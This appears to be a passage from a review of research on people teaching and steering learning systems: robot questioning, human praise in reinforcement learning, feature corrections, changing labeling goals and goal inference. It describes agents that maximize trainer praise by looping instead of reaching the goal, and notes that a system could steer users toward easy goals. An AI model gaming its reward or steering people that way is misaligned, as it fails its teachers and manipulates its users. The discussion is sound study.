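An oracle will also answer any number of questions without objecting. Maya Cakmak, Crystal Chao and Andrea Thomaz, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied whether people would do the same for the robot Simon, which has a torso, two arms and an expressive head. Their earlier pilot study, *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, proposed that a learner's questions could help its teacher by showing where the learner was uncertain.

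*Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012) describes a nine-person pilot that mostly showed how a robot's questions can fail. The robot, Simon, used gestures and colored lights to ask seven participants for examples, but five of them didn't realize these were requests. Those five taught less accurately on average than the two participants whose robot never asked anything. Of the two who understood the requests, one was glad to let Simon lead and stopped keeping track of what it still had to learn, while the other felt an urge to "disobey". The two who were never asked anything wished that the robot would ask questions, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

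In the main experiment, Simon asked its questions aloud. Cakmak and colleagues had 24 people teach it simple concepts by arranging two paper shapes on a table. Each shape had a color, a form and a size, which allowed 552 arrangements. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square, whatever their other features. The teacher could tell Simon whether an arrangement was a house, or test Simon by asking it. Everyone taught one concept in each of four modes.

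| Mode | When Simon asked a question |
|---|---|
| Silent | Never |
| Constant | After every label |
| Conditional | After a label that taught it nothing, or when more than 80% of possible arrangements would teach it nothing |
| On request | When the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?" |

Simon kept a list of the rules that best fitted the examples so far. It looked for an arrangement that split these rules as evenly as possible, so that either answer would eliminate about half of them. To keep its requests simple, it asked the teacher to replace only one of the two shapes at a time. Some questions were therefore only steps toward a useful arrangement, and Simon could already predict the answers. The experimenters told people they didn't have to do what Simon asked.

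When Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. Even with 552 arrangements, people found it hard to keep track of what they had covered. When Simon asked questions, its final accuracy was significantly higher, more people taught the concept exactly, and Simon needed fewer labeled examples to identify it. Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference in learning between the three modes with questions.

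However, the sessions were not significantly shorter, because people kept teaching after Simon had finished learning. They tended to underestimate the robot's accuracy when it asked questions and overestimate it when it was silent. Overestimating is worse for learning because people stop teaching too early, but underestimating used up the time that the questions might have saved.

### What people disliked about the questions

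In their later article, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues discuss this experiment under the heading "Users Are People, Not Oracles". They report that people found the constant questions annoying and unbalanced, and that some said they would "turn their brain off" or "lose track of what they were teaching". The original paper also reports these complaints, but it presents the questions more favorably than the heading suggests.

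People rated Simon as more intelligent in every mode with questions than in the silent mode, which they also enjoyed less and one person called "very dull". They rated the constant mode easiest to teach in. One participant found it easy "because I didn't have to think", the same loss of attention that others complained about. However, the differences in ease were not statistically significant, and many people seem to have rated how intuitive they found the concept itself.

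The clearest difference between the constant mode and the others was that people felt significantly less in control with it. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), they rated it 4.46 on average, close to an even split. When they had to choose between the conditional and on-request modes, two-thirds preferred the on-request mode, which let them decide when Simon could ask questions. The remaining third liked the conditional mode because it took less effort and seemed more balanced. Others found its questions confusing because they couldn't tell why Simon asked when it did.

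Judging by the ratings, people probably objected to losing control of the lesson rather than to being asked questions, but the experiment can't fully establish this. The on-request mode gave teachers more control but also let them have fewer questions, and either could explain why they liked it. Comparing it with the conditional mode is fairer, because Simon didn't ask after every label in either mode, although the conditional mode had the extra disadvantage of seeming random.

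Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to answer a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked less often, but the share was larger in the constant mode. One reason was that the other modes produced more uninformative questions, which people often noticed and ignored. Cakmak and colleagues also suggest that teachers who have led from the start are reluctant to hand over control later. However, people turned down a larger share of the informative questions in the constant mode. A designer who looked only at how many questions people answered would have concluded that the constant mode suited people best.

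### Dividing the lesson between teacher and learner

Designers therefore have to work with teachers who want to lead but lose track of what they have covered. In their 2011 paper, Cakmak and Thomaz propose that the teacher and the learner each handle the part of the lesson they do better. They used the same kind of concept, but this time people taught it to a virtual character.

After someone shows the character one house, 64 rules are still possible, because each of the six features may or may not matter. The teacher knows which three are irrelevant and can change all of them at once in a second house, which leaves 8 rules. If the learner changed several features at once and the result was no longer a house, the example wouldn't reveal which change was responsible. After the teacher's second house, the learner can test the other three features one at a time, leaving 4 rules, then 2, then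 1. The lesson takes five examples, compared with seven if the learner takes over after the first house.

When Cakmak and Thomaz let people teach as they liked, most began with a positive example, and their examples worked much better than randomly chosen ones but fell short of the ideal. People who received instructions for the entire lesson did better, mainly because they changed the irrelevant features together, but most couldn't remember which relevant features they had already tested. In a follow-up, ten people received instructions for only the first two examples, then pressed a button marked "Any questions?" until the learner had no more questions. All ten taught the concept exactly, with the smallest possible number of examples or close to it. Another ten had the button but no instructions, and didn't discover the efficient way to begin.

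This procedure also lets teachers decide when to take questions, which most people had preferred with Simon. With these concepts, the learner can do the part that people find hard to remember, and do it just as well as they can. The procedure depends on this, and Cakmak and Thomaz leave open whether it is true of other kinds of concept.

### How far these findings reach

People also dislike constant questions from systems other than robots. Amershi and colleagues say that Guillory and Bilmes (2011) reported similar findings for a movie recommendation system that chose which films to ask people about. The agreement is useful because the setting is so different. Someone looking for a film to watch did not set out to teach the system, and might have even less patience for questions. But Amershi and colleagues give no figures for the study, so it supports the general finding without showing how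 strong the dislike is or whether giving people more control would reduce it.

The Simon study also has design weaknesses. Every participant used the silent mode first, and each mode was always used to teach the same concept, such as "house" for the silent mode. Practice may therefore explain part of the improvement when Simon began asking questions, and some of the differences between modes may come from the concepts taught. An experimenter entered the teacher's spoken commands by hand and checked what the camera saw, so people did not have to deal with a robot that misheard them. With 24 participants, the study could have missed moderate differences between the modes.

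The concepts were also simple. The experimenters gave the teacher an exact definition of a house and displayed it on a whiteboard. The car prices were just as clear. Few people could define an urgent email or a tidy room that precisely, and they would label borderline cases less consistently. A learner that looks for the most uncertain examples would tend to ask about these cases. People might need the learner's questions more in such tasks, to discover cases they hadn't considered, but they would also find them harder to answer.

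Some questions also take more work to answer than others. In a study with 18 people, *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) found that people took about 3 seconds to say whether a movement Simon had just made was correct, but 24 seconds to guide its arm through a new demonstration. People may also want to tell a learner things that fit neither kind of question, such as which features matter. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* describes how a learner that picks each question only for its own benefit can make the teacher's job harder. The teacher then slows down or makes more mistakes, so the learner may get worse labels even if it needs fewer of them.

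The oracle assumption is more reasonable for people who label data for a living. Amershi and colleagues note that active learning has had successes in tasks such as sorting text and recognizing objects, where the labelers are often paid to work over long periods. Their job is to answer a stream of similar questions, and they don't need to keep track of what the model has learned. The people who compare answers for preference learning are often in a similar position. Paid labelers still make mistakes, as the errors on Mechanical Turk show, but pay makes them likely to answer the next question, whereas someone teaching a robot at home can just walk away.

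## What people convey besides labels: praise, guidance and explanations

The people who taught Simon could tell it only whether an arrangement of shapes was a house. That works for a single concept, but a task like baking a cake takes a long series of actions, and a teacher may find it easier to praise or criticize each action as it happens. This is called *evaluative feedback*, and it is usually given as a positive or negative number. In *reinforcement learning*, the kind of machine learning driven by rewards, a designer can use a person's feedback as the reward. But the usual algorithms are designed for rewards that follow a fixed rule, and people's praise and criticism don't follow one.

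### Teaching a robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. At first it acted more or less at random. Players dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, with a value between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The researchers told players that they could give Sophie feedback but not instructions.

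All but one of the players taught Sophie the task, and 69.8% of their rewards were positive. Most players already praised more than they criticized in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' first explanation, that Sophie earned more praise as it improved. Some players said they believed Sophie would learn better from praise. Others may have felt bad about criticizing Sophie, or stopped because criticism had no visible effect. Sophie's algorithm adjusted its estimates after each message, but its behavior often didn't change until it failed and started again.

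Players also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. When Sophie was facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 players praised an empty bowl or tray on it. Sophie had done nothing with the object to earn a reward, so the praise makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Sophie's algorithm ignored which object a message was about and applied the reward to whatever had just happened, so praise for the bowl might have rewarded Sophie for putting down the eggs.

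Amershi and colleagues, discussing the fuller study that Thomaz and Breazeal published in 2008, say that these players violated their instructions. That seems a little harsh, since the instructions also said that clicking on an object would tell Sophie "this is what I'm talking about", which sounds like an invitation to point. Many players later stopped clicking on objects because it didn't seem to work. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and the algorithm to accept guidance, Sophie learned significantly better, though Amershi and colleagues don't say by how much.

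People mix guidance with feedback in other settings too. *How people talk when teaching a robot* sorts teachers' speech into direction before an action, guidance while the learner shows what it is about to do, and feedback afterwards. In a study by Kaochar and colleagues that Amershi and colleagues describe, people taught a simulated drone by demonstration, by giving examples of a concept, or by feedback. Nobody used feedback alone, and people generally gave it after teaching in another way. An interface that accepts only praise and criticism therefore leaves out much of what teachers try to convey, and some teachers will use praise to convey it anyway.

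### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin found that this bias toward praise can ruin training. They first checked how common it was. Of Sophie's 18 trainers, 16 had praised more often than they criticized in the first quarter of training. In two other experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than criticism overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight people gave more praise than criticism even though the Tetris programs they trained cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

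The harm comes from how a reinforcement learner values the future. It adds up the rewards it expects, but multiplies each by a *discount factor* for every step it has to wait. With a factor of 0.9, a point of praise is worth 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. Suppose a trainer gives one point for every step, and the lesson ends when the agent reaches the goal. The agent can wander forever or reach the goal in three steps:

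Wandering: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Reaching the goal: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

An agent that maximizes praise will wander unless the trainer gives enough extra praise at the goal. On the last step before the goal, the agent can still choose to wander, which is worth 10 points, so reaching the goal must earn more than 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it must earn more than 100, and with a factor of 1, no finite amount is enough.

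Real trainers don't praise every step, but the problem arises whenever an agent can repeat a loop that earns more praise than criticism, which Knox and Stone call a *positive circuit*. If a trainer gives one point for each step toward the goal and nothing for steps away from it, the agent can move back and forth and earn an average of half a point per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward for doing this indefinitely is about 50 points.

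They tested this with records from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. From each person's feedback they built a model that predicted the praise for any action, then trained a new learner to maximize the predicted praise. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. The learners collected more predicted praise with a factor of 1 than with 0, even though they did far worse at the task. However, these trainers had taught an agent that considered only immediate praise, so they had no chance to notice the problem and adjust.

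In a second experiment, 42 people on Mechanical Turk guided a simulated robot through a small maze to some water, and each robot learned with one of five discount factors. The robots succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. Thirty-five people gave feedback that contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those who criticized more than they praised.

This experiment also showed that people's bias toward praise can change. Everyone whose robot considered only immediate praise gave it more praise than criticism, but with discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most people criticized more than they praised. One trainer in the 0.9 group explained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But adapting was rarely enough, and five of the seven people at each of the two highest settings still left a positive circuit.

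### Short-sighted agents and lessons that don't end

The simplest remedy is to set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent considers only the praise it expects for its next action. An agent that earns a point for a step forward and nothing for a step back will then go forward. Knox and Stone's earlier program TAMER works this way. They found that other researchers teaching agents by human reward had also used lower discount factors than is usual in reinforcement learning, although nobody had pointed out the pattern. But the trainer then has to micromanage. The agent learns which action to take in each place but not what the actions are for, so it may not know what to do when something blocks its usual route.

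Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried a second remedy, in which the agent returns to the start after reaching the goal and continues to collect praise. In the worked example, an agent that keeps returning to the goal now also earns one point per step forever, which is worth 10, the same as wandering. Any extra praise at the goal then makes going there the better choice. More generally, if no course of action ends, an extra point on every step adds the same amount to all of them, so a uniform positive bias cancels out. If reaching the goal ends the lesson, the same extra point adds 10 to wandering but only 2.71 to the three-step route.

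With this change, success in the maze was similar for all discount factors below 1. Far-sighted agents also seemed to learn something about the goal. When Knox and Stone placed an obstacle on the best route for agents that had learned the task, 9 of the 19 with a factor of 0.99 still reached the goal another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower factors. When they started the agents from ten places off the usual route, 18 of the 19 reached the goal from all ten, though some may have visited those places during training.

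The second remedy has so far worked well only on a small scale. The maze had 30 cells, few enough for the program to recompute the value of every cell about 40 times between steps. In larger tasks, programs mostly update the values of places near the agent. When Knox and Stone imposed this limit in the same maze, agents took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, instead of 70. They suspect the positive bias was again the cause. Unvisited cells started with a value of zero, so places where the agent had already collected praise had higher values than those it had yet to explore.

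Knox and Stone rejected making all feedback negative, although that would also break the circuits. An agent that only lost points would try to reach any ending as quickly as possible, and its trainer could no longer teach it that some endings are failures.

### Praise for getting better

A trainer may also praise a mediocre action because it is an improvement. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that most algorithms wrongly assume that feedback on an action doesn't depend on how the learner has been behaving. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog's behavior was scripted. In the first two rounds it walked through the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took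 the detour. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward).

| Behavior in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 9.8 |
| Took the same detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People whose dog had been doing worse praised the same step that the others criticized. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than what the learner would normally do. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of 5 for a learner that usually takes the worst one and −5 for a learner that usually takes the best.

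The experiment supports the general claim better than it supports this formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, so the formula predicts that people would leave the slider near the middle, but they punished the dog. It also predicts that they would be harshest toward the dogs that had got worse, and they weren't. People may have been comparing each dog with the progress they expected from it. The researchers had also told people at the start whether their dog was bad, alright or good, which probably made them pay more attention to improvement.

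MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as an advantage, so praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, whatever feedback came before. TAMER instead predicts how much reward an action will receive, which can fail when a trainer gives less feedback. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach a small wheeled robot to stay put near a ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer gave it a single reward. TAMER then lowered its estimate of the reward for staying, and the robot drove off.

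COACH learned all five behaviors the researchers tried on this robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three of them. But the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed for, including giving less praise as the robot improved. It is unclear how often untrained people teach like this. Earlier studies had found that trainers gave less feedback over time, but Sophie's players gave more over the first three quarters of their sessions, apparently because they realized their feedback was helping.

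### Telling a classifier why it is wrong

People can also tell a classifier more than the correct label. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Stumpf and colleagues showed people explanations of how a program had sorted emails and asked them to correct its mistakes in any way they liked. The explanations were paper mockups, so that people wouldn't hold back because they thought the system was finished. People made about 500 suggestions. They proposed other features for the program to use, told it to give some features more or less weight, and changed what information it extracted from the text.

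Because this study used paper instead of a working classifier, it shows what people want to tell a classifier but not whether doing so would help. Kulesza and colleagues (2011) let people correct a working classifier. A user could ask why the program had filed a message under one topic and not another, and see a bar graph of how strongly it associated each word with each topic. If the program linked "job" more closely to news than to résumés, the user could drag the bars to correct it. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate.

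However, every participant ran into difficulties. They had trouble choosing which of the thousands of words to adjust, and they often couldn't understand why changing one made the program treat seemingly unrelated messages differently. The classifier was a *naive Bayes* model, which treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the evidence together. An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible correction can cause a new error. Suppose "job" counts 2 to 1 in favor of news, and "experience" counts 3 to 2 in favor of résumés. A job application containing both words has odds of 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4 of being a résumé, so the program files it under news. If the user reverses the weight of "job", the odds become 2 × 3/2 = 3, and the program files the application correctly. But a news story about job losses contains "job" and "economy", which counts 3 to 2 in favor of news. The change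 raises the story's odds of being a résumé from 1/3 to 4/3, so the program now misfiles it.

A label can do less of this kind of damage because it applies to only one message, and the algorithm balances it against all the other labels. Changing a word's weight affects every message that contains the word, including many the user has never seen. Amershi and colleagues warn that some new forms of input and output can make the model less accurate. They don't say by how much, and most people in Kulesza and colleagues' study did gain. This evidence shows that editing features is risky and hard to do well, but not that it usually does harm.

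Other kinds of rich input draw on what people know best, such as their own tastes and priorities. Vig, Sen and Riedl (2011) let users of a film recommendation site respond to a suggestion with requests such as "like this, but less violent". In their study, 89% of participants liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it, though these figures measure enjoyment and not whether people found better films. ManiMatrix, by Kapoor and colleagues (2010), lets people indicate which mistakes matter most to them. Someone who hates losing real email to the spam folder can click to reduce that type of error and see which other errors become more common as a result. People new to machine learning could quickly get the behavior they wanted. This is encouraging for Horvitz's rule, which depends on the same kind of information.

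### Showing the teacher what the model has learned

What people tell a learning system also depends on what it shows them. CueFlik, a program for training image classifiers from examples, originally displayed all the images, ranked by how well they matched what the user seemed to be looking for. This ranking didn't show clearly how good the model was or help the user choose what to label next. Fogarty and colleagues (2008) compared it with a display of only the best and worst matches. People using the shorter display could judge the model more quickly and trained significantly better models.

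A year later, Amershi and colleagues improved on this with a display that gave an overview of the model's quality and suggested images that would be especially informative to label. The person chose among the suggestions, which left them more control than Simon's constant questions did.

CueFlik's users also wanted to be able to reverse their actions. In 2010 Amershi and colleagues added undo and redo, a way to remove labels, and a visual history of earlier models that users could return to. People used these features and reached better final models in the same amount of time, even though they performed more actions. One person said that working without them "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". People evidently give some labels just to see what will happen, and withdraw them if they don't like the result. A system that keeps every label permanently will treat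 these experiments as considered opinions.

Rosenthal and Dey (2010) studied how to help people avoid wrong labels. When their program asked for a label, it could show relevant details of the item, an explanation of them, its own guess, and how uncertain it was. In one study, people sorted strangers' emails and judged how interruptible strangers were. In another, they labeled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In both, people labeled most accurately when the program showed enough context and its guess but not its uncertainty. Amershi and colleagues, who report the result, don't explain why showing uncertainty didn't help. It may have been one more thing to read, or made people doubt correct guesses.

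Uncertainty information may still help to motivate trainers. In a 51-person study that Knox co-authored, showing trainers how uncertain an agent was, or how well it was performing, could lead them to train it for longer and give more feedback. A designer might therefore show uncertainty to keep a volunteer interested and leave it out when accurate labels matter more.

People also seem willing to learn how a system works. Kulesza and colleagues (2012) gave users of a music recommender a 15-minute tutorial on how it chose songs and what its controls did. Users responded well, and those who learned more about the system while using it were more satisfied with its recommendations. Either could have led to the other, because people who like their recommendations may be more curious about where they come from.

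### Which departures from labeling to use

The evidence that people's input carries usable information is strongest for guidance. Sophie's players were trying to tell it something true about the task, but their clicks were misleading noise until the algorithm was changed to interpret what they meant, after which Sophie learned better. Designers who find people "misusing" a feedback channel should therefore find out what those people mean before filtering out their input.

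A learner can infer much less from the total amount of praise than from differences in praise between actions. Trainers praised hopeless Tetris players, so an agent can't conclude from frequent praise that it is doing well. But short-sighted agents learned their tasks from trainers who were just as generous, because some actions earned more praise than others. Feedback that depends on the learner's recent behavior is probably informative too, because it shows how the trainer wants that behavior to change. It is still unclear how to decode this feedback when the trainer is an ordinary person and not a researcher who designed the algorithm.

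A user who corrects a feature, for example by saying that "job" belongs with résumés, knows something about language that may be missing from the program, but can't foresee how the change will affect thousands of other messages. It would make sense to test such a correction on messages that already have labels and show the user which ones would change topic before accepting it. Preferences about errors need less checking, since only the user can say which mistakes bother them most.

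Labels, like these richer signals, can mislead a program. Rosenthal and Dey's participants labeled more accurately when they could see the program's guess, but a hurried person may accept the guess without looking closely. The program would then learn from its own guess, and if the guess was wrong, the label would confirm the error.

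## Goals that form during the work, and the goals of other people

A hurried person who accepts a program's guess as a label may have had no firm view beforehand. Most of the methods described so far do not account for this. LookOut's classifier, Simon's questions and the theory of active learning all assume that what the user wants is settled before the system tries to find it out. They also assume that only the user's wants matter, although a program that schedules meetings affects everyone it invites. These assumptions simplify the calculations, but it is not safe to rely on either of them.

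### Suchman's argument against plans

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) opens by comparing two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and checks every move against it, and if something unexpected happens, he has to change the plan before he can respond. A navigator from Truk, an island group in Micronesia, has a destination but no charted course. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water against the boat, and can point to his destination at any time but can't describe his route. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, took the comparison from Thomas Gladwin. The work was her thesis, and it became a book in 1987.

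According to Suchman, researchers in AI and cognitive science took the European navigator as their model of all purposeful action. They assumed that a plan in a person's head directs what the person does, and that other people understand the person by recognizing the plan. If so, a machine can help by inferring its user's plan from the user's actions.

Suchman's argument against this begins with the fact that plans made beforehand have to be vague, because nobody can foresee all the circumstances in which they will act. She thinks this vagueness is useful, though AI researchers saw it as a defect and tried to make plans more precise. She compares a plan to a map, which can omit most of the terrain because the traveler can also look at it. Plans that people reconstruct afterwards are incomplete too, because they leave out the improvising. She concludes that a plan is one of the things people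 use while they work out what to do, and that it neither determines nor fully describes what they do.

She then argues that watching someone never conclusively shows what they intend, because any behavior fits many possible intentions and people can carry out any intention in many ways. People still understand each other because they share a situation and can notice and repair misunderstandings. A lecturer who sees puzzled faces, for example, goes over the point again.

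A machine has much less information to work with. Suchman studied people using a large photocopier with an "expert" help system. The system asked users to describe the job, for instance whether the original was bound, and then displayed instructions for that job. It could detect only a few traces of the users' actions, which it matched with a fixed set of meanings, while the users drew on everything they could see to interpret the machine. Suchman accepts that designers have to give a machine a description of the situation in place of the situation itself, but she objects that they tend to confuse the two and so never study how well the description fits.

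This objection to goal inference is less damaging than it first appears. The navigator from Truk has a definite goal throughout the voyage, and LookOut only had to infer whether its user wanted to schedule something, which is closer to guessing the navigator's destination than his course. Suchman also holds that the details of both intentions and actions depend on circumstances. But the navigators don't illustrate this point about intentions, which would require an example of people whose destination changes on the way.

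In *Shifting viewpoints*, Winograd (2006) describes a related division within both AI and HCI. Researchers with a *rationalistic* orientation try to model what people know and want, then build systems that reason from the model. Researchers with a *design* orientation expect any such model to miss something important, so they have people try prototypes and revise them based on what happens.

Winograd had himself built a celebrated system of the rationalistic kind, SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It carried out typed commands about colored blocks on a simulated table. *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* explains that SHRDLU had complete knowledge of this small world. Winograd could therefore anticipate most of what a user might ask it to do, which no designer can do for an office. The contrast is useful, but researchers can combine the two orientations, as Horvitz's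 group did when they based Lumière's model of the user on studies of people at work.

### Labelers who redraw the category

Better evidence that goals change comes from labeling, a task in which one might expect them to stay fixed. Suppose someone has to sort web pages into those about cats and those that aren't. Ordinary pet pages are easy, but then she finds a shop selling cat posters, a page about lions, and a blog that sometimes mentions a cat. She has to decide what she means by "about cats", and her decision may contradict labels she has already given. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this *concept evolution*, a change in a person's idea of the category they are labeling.

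In a study reported in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave a page the same label 81.7% of the time, so about 37 of the 200 labels changed. For six of the nine, the changes were significant on a test of symmetry, which checks whether labels moved more in one direction than the other. Careless slips should move about as many pages into a category as out of it, so a lopsided shift suggests that the expert had moved the category's boundary.

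The four-week gap makes the cause uncertain. The experts may have refined the category as they saw more pages, or forgotten how they had defined it. Either way, they were less consistent than the oracle in active learning theory, which would have given the same answers both times.

A learning algorithm can't easily distinguish a change of mind from a mistake. If the labeler accepts the first ten lion pages and rejects the next ten, an algorithm that treats the disagreement as random noise will estimate that a lion page has an even chance of belonging to the category, which the labeler never believed.

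Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, *structured labeling*, keeps the two main categories but lets people make and name groups within each one. The labeler can put the lion pages in their own group and move the whole group at once if she later changes her mind. She can also merge and split groups. In an assisted version, the program recommends a group for each new page and shows her similar pages. With structured labeling, people revised their labels significantly more often than with the traditional method and labeled more consistently, and they preferred it.

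The extra revisions suggest that people have second thoughts that ordinary labeling tools give them no easy way to act on. Greater consistency doesn't show that their definitions were better, since people can apply a bad definition consistently. The assisted version may also influence the definition, because recommending a group suggests which items belong together.

Professional analysts have the same difficulty. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018) describes how people sorting customer comments or social media messages start with only a loose idea of the categories and develop better ones as they read. *Machine Teaching* (2017) lists concept evolution among the problems that slow model building and that traditional machine learning does not address. These cases, along with the Wekinator students who changed their goals to fit the model, suggest that people often need to see examples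 before they can decide what they want.

### How far a probability can stretch

Someone defending Horvitz's approach could accept all of this. A system's list of possible goals can include vague ones as well as precise ones, so it might give a probability of 0.6 to "a meeting sometime this week" without settling on a day. It can revise its probabilities as the user works. Horvitz also told designers to let users refine a result, and CueFlik's users could return to earlier models when they changed their minds. With these features, a system can keep track of a goal that develops considerably during the work.

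The approach fails when the user arrives at a goal that isn't on the list. Suppose a colleague writes that they should talk about the budget this week. The assistant considers three possibilities: the user wants a meeting (0.5), a phone call (0.3) or nothing (0.2). It opens the calendar and she closes it, which rules out the meeting and leaves 0.6 for the call and 0.4 for nothing. She then starts writing to the colleague. The assistant expects this 80% of the time from someone who wants a call and 20% of the time from someone who wants nothing, so the probability of a call rises to

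(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86.

With the thresholds from the LookOut example, that is high enough to act on. But when the user saw how full the calendar was, she decided to circulate a draft budget and collect written comments instead. She didn't have this goal when the email arrived, and the assistant gave it a probability of zero. More evidence can't raise that probability, because updating multiplies it by how well the goal explains the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. As she works toward the new goal, the assistant instead assigns more probability to one it had already considered.

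More generally, Kaur and colleagues argue that a system's confidence is relative to its own model of the task, so low uncertainty doesn't show that the model is adequate. They add that acting early can remove evidence that the model doesn't fit the task. If the assistant proposes a call and the colleague accepts, for example, the result will look like a success even if the model was wrong.

A designer could reserve some probability for "something else", which is worth doing because it makes the assistant less likely to assign such a high probability to the phone call. But the designer would have to guess how people with unlisted goals behave, and the assistant can't carry out "something else", so it can only wait or ask an open question.

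Language models make the list far less rigid because they can propose new goals partway through a conversation. This largely answers the objection for goals that the user already has but the designer overlooked. It works less well for goals she forms in response to what the system shows her. Paek and Horvitz calculated the value of a question from what its answer would reveal about an existing state. If the options the system shows affect which goal she forms, the system is influencing her goal as well as learning about it. It could try to predict the effect of each option, but a prediction doesn't determine which goal it should lead her to. A system that learned only from whether she accepted the result would do well by steering her toward whatever was easiest to provide.

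People may be easy to steer. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked someone they believed was a counselor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found coherent advice in them. When two answers conflicted, some students decided that the counselor had learned more in the meantime or had a deeper purpose, and others reinterpreted his earlier answer.

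### What current systems assume about the user

In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 interactive AI systems, nearly all published between 2016 and 2026 at leading HCI venues. They coded six features of how each system treats its user's intent. One feature, which they call the *gap*, concerns details the user has left open, such as the time of a meeting.

| Type of gap | Example | What systems mostly do |
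|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Any free hour will do | Turn the open details into settings, or fill in defaults |
| Underexpressed | She wants Tuesday at ten but hasn't said so | Propose an interpretation for her to confirm or correct |
| Indeterminate | She will know only when she sees some options | Generate candidates for her to react to |

Horvitz's rule suits the underexpressed case best, because the user already has an answer for the system to find. Ram and colleagues found that underconstrained and indeterminate gaps together make up a large part of their sample, so many current research systems don't assume that the user arrives with a complete goal. However, their sample included only open-ended creative work such as writing, coding and design, where unfinished goals are probably most common. They also say that designers usually focus on how to express an outcome and seldom on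 whether the user has formed one. This is hard to reconcile with their result unless most of the open details were underconstrained.

Almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative wish from a firm decision, which is another way of assuming that the user has a definite goal. Most act on anything the user communicates. Someone who types "maybe lunch on Thursday" may really be thinking of lunch on Thursday, so a system could be right to give it a probability of 0.9 even though she hasn't decided. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system should respond to a likely but tentative wish with a preview, and carry out the action only when the user is committed to it. Horvitz's calculation could allow for this by giving a lower value to acting on a tentative wish, but the system would first have to represent the difference between a wish and a decision.

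They also found that systems rarely keep track of who contributed what to a goal that the user and system developed together. They warn that over many exchanges, users may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. A record of each contribution would let users check where an idea came from, but it might not stop them from reading too much into it. Garfinkel's students read too much into the answers they received even though they knew who had given them.

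The review describes the assumptions built into designs, which may differ from what their users had in mind. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 50 papers and resolved their disagreements, but only one of them coded each remaining paper. This method is adequate for identifying a pattern as strong as the one about tentative wishes, but less adequate for finer comparisons.

### A meeting that suits one person in five

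Even a system that followed its user's goal perfectly could make other people worse off. Suppose a manager asks her assistant to find an hour for a meeting with four colleagues. Late Thursday afternoon suits her best, but one colleague has to collect a child then, another lives where it will be ten at night, and the other two would lose their only free afternoon. Tuesday morning is a little worse for her and much better for them. The invented numbers below measure the manager's convenience and her colleagues' burdens on the same scale.

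| | Thursday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the manager | 1 | 0.7 |
| Burden on each colleague | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Burden on all four | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value minus total burden | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Horvitz's four outcomes don't account for the colleagues. An assistant that applies his rule using only the manager's utilities will choose Thursday, and inferring her wishes more accurately will only make it more confident in that choice.

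Value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s onward, calls the people left out of this calculation *indirect stakeholders*, meaning people whom a system affects although they don't use it. Designers who follow the approach identify these people and find out what matters to them, ideally before building anything. Here they would probably discover the child and the time zone. The approach fits Bannon's view of workers as actors who coordinate with one another, since a meeting is shared work and the manager's satisfaction is only part of whether it goes well.

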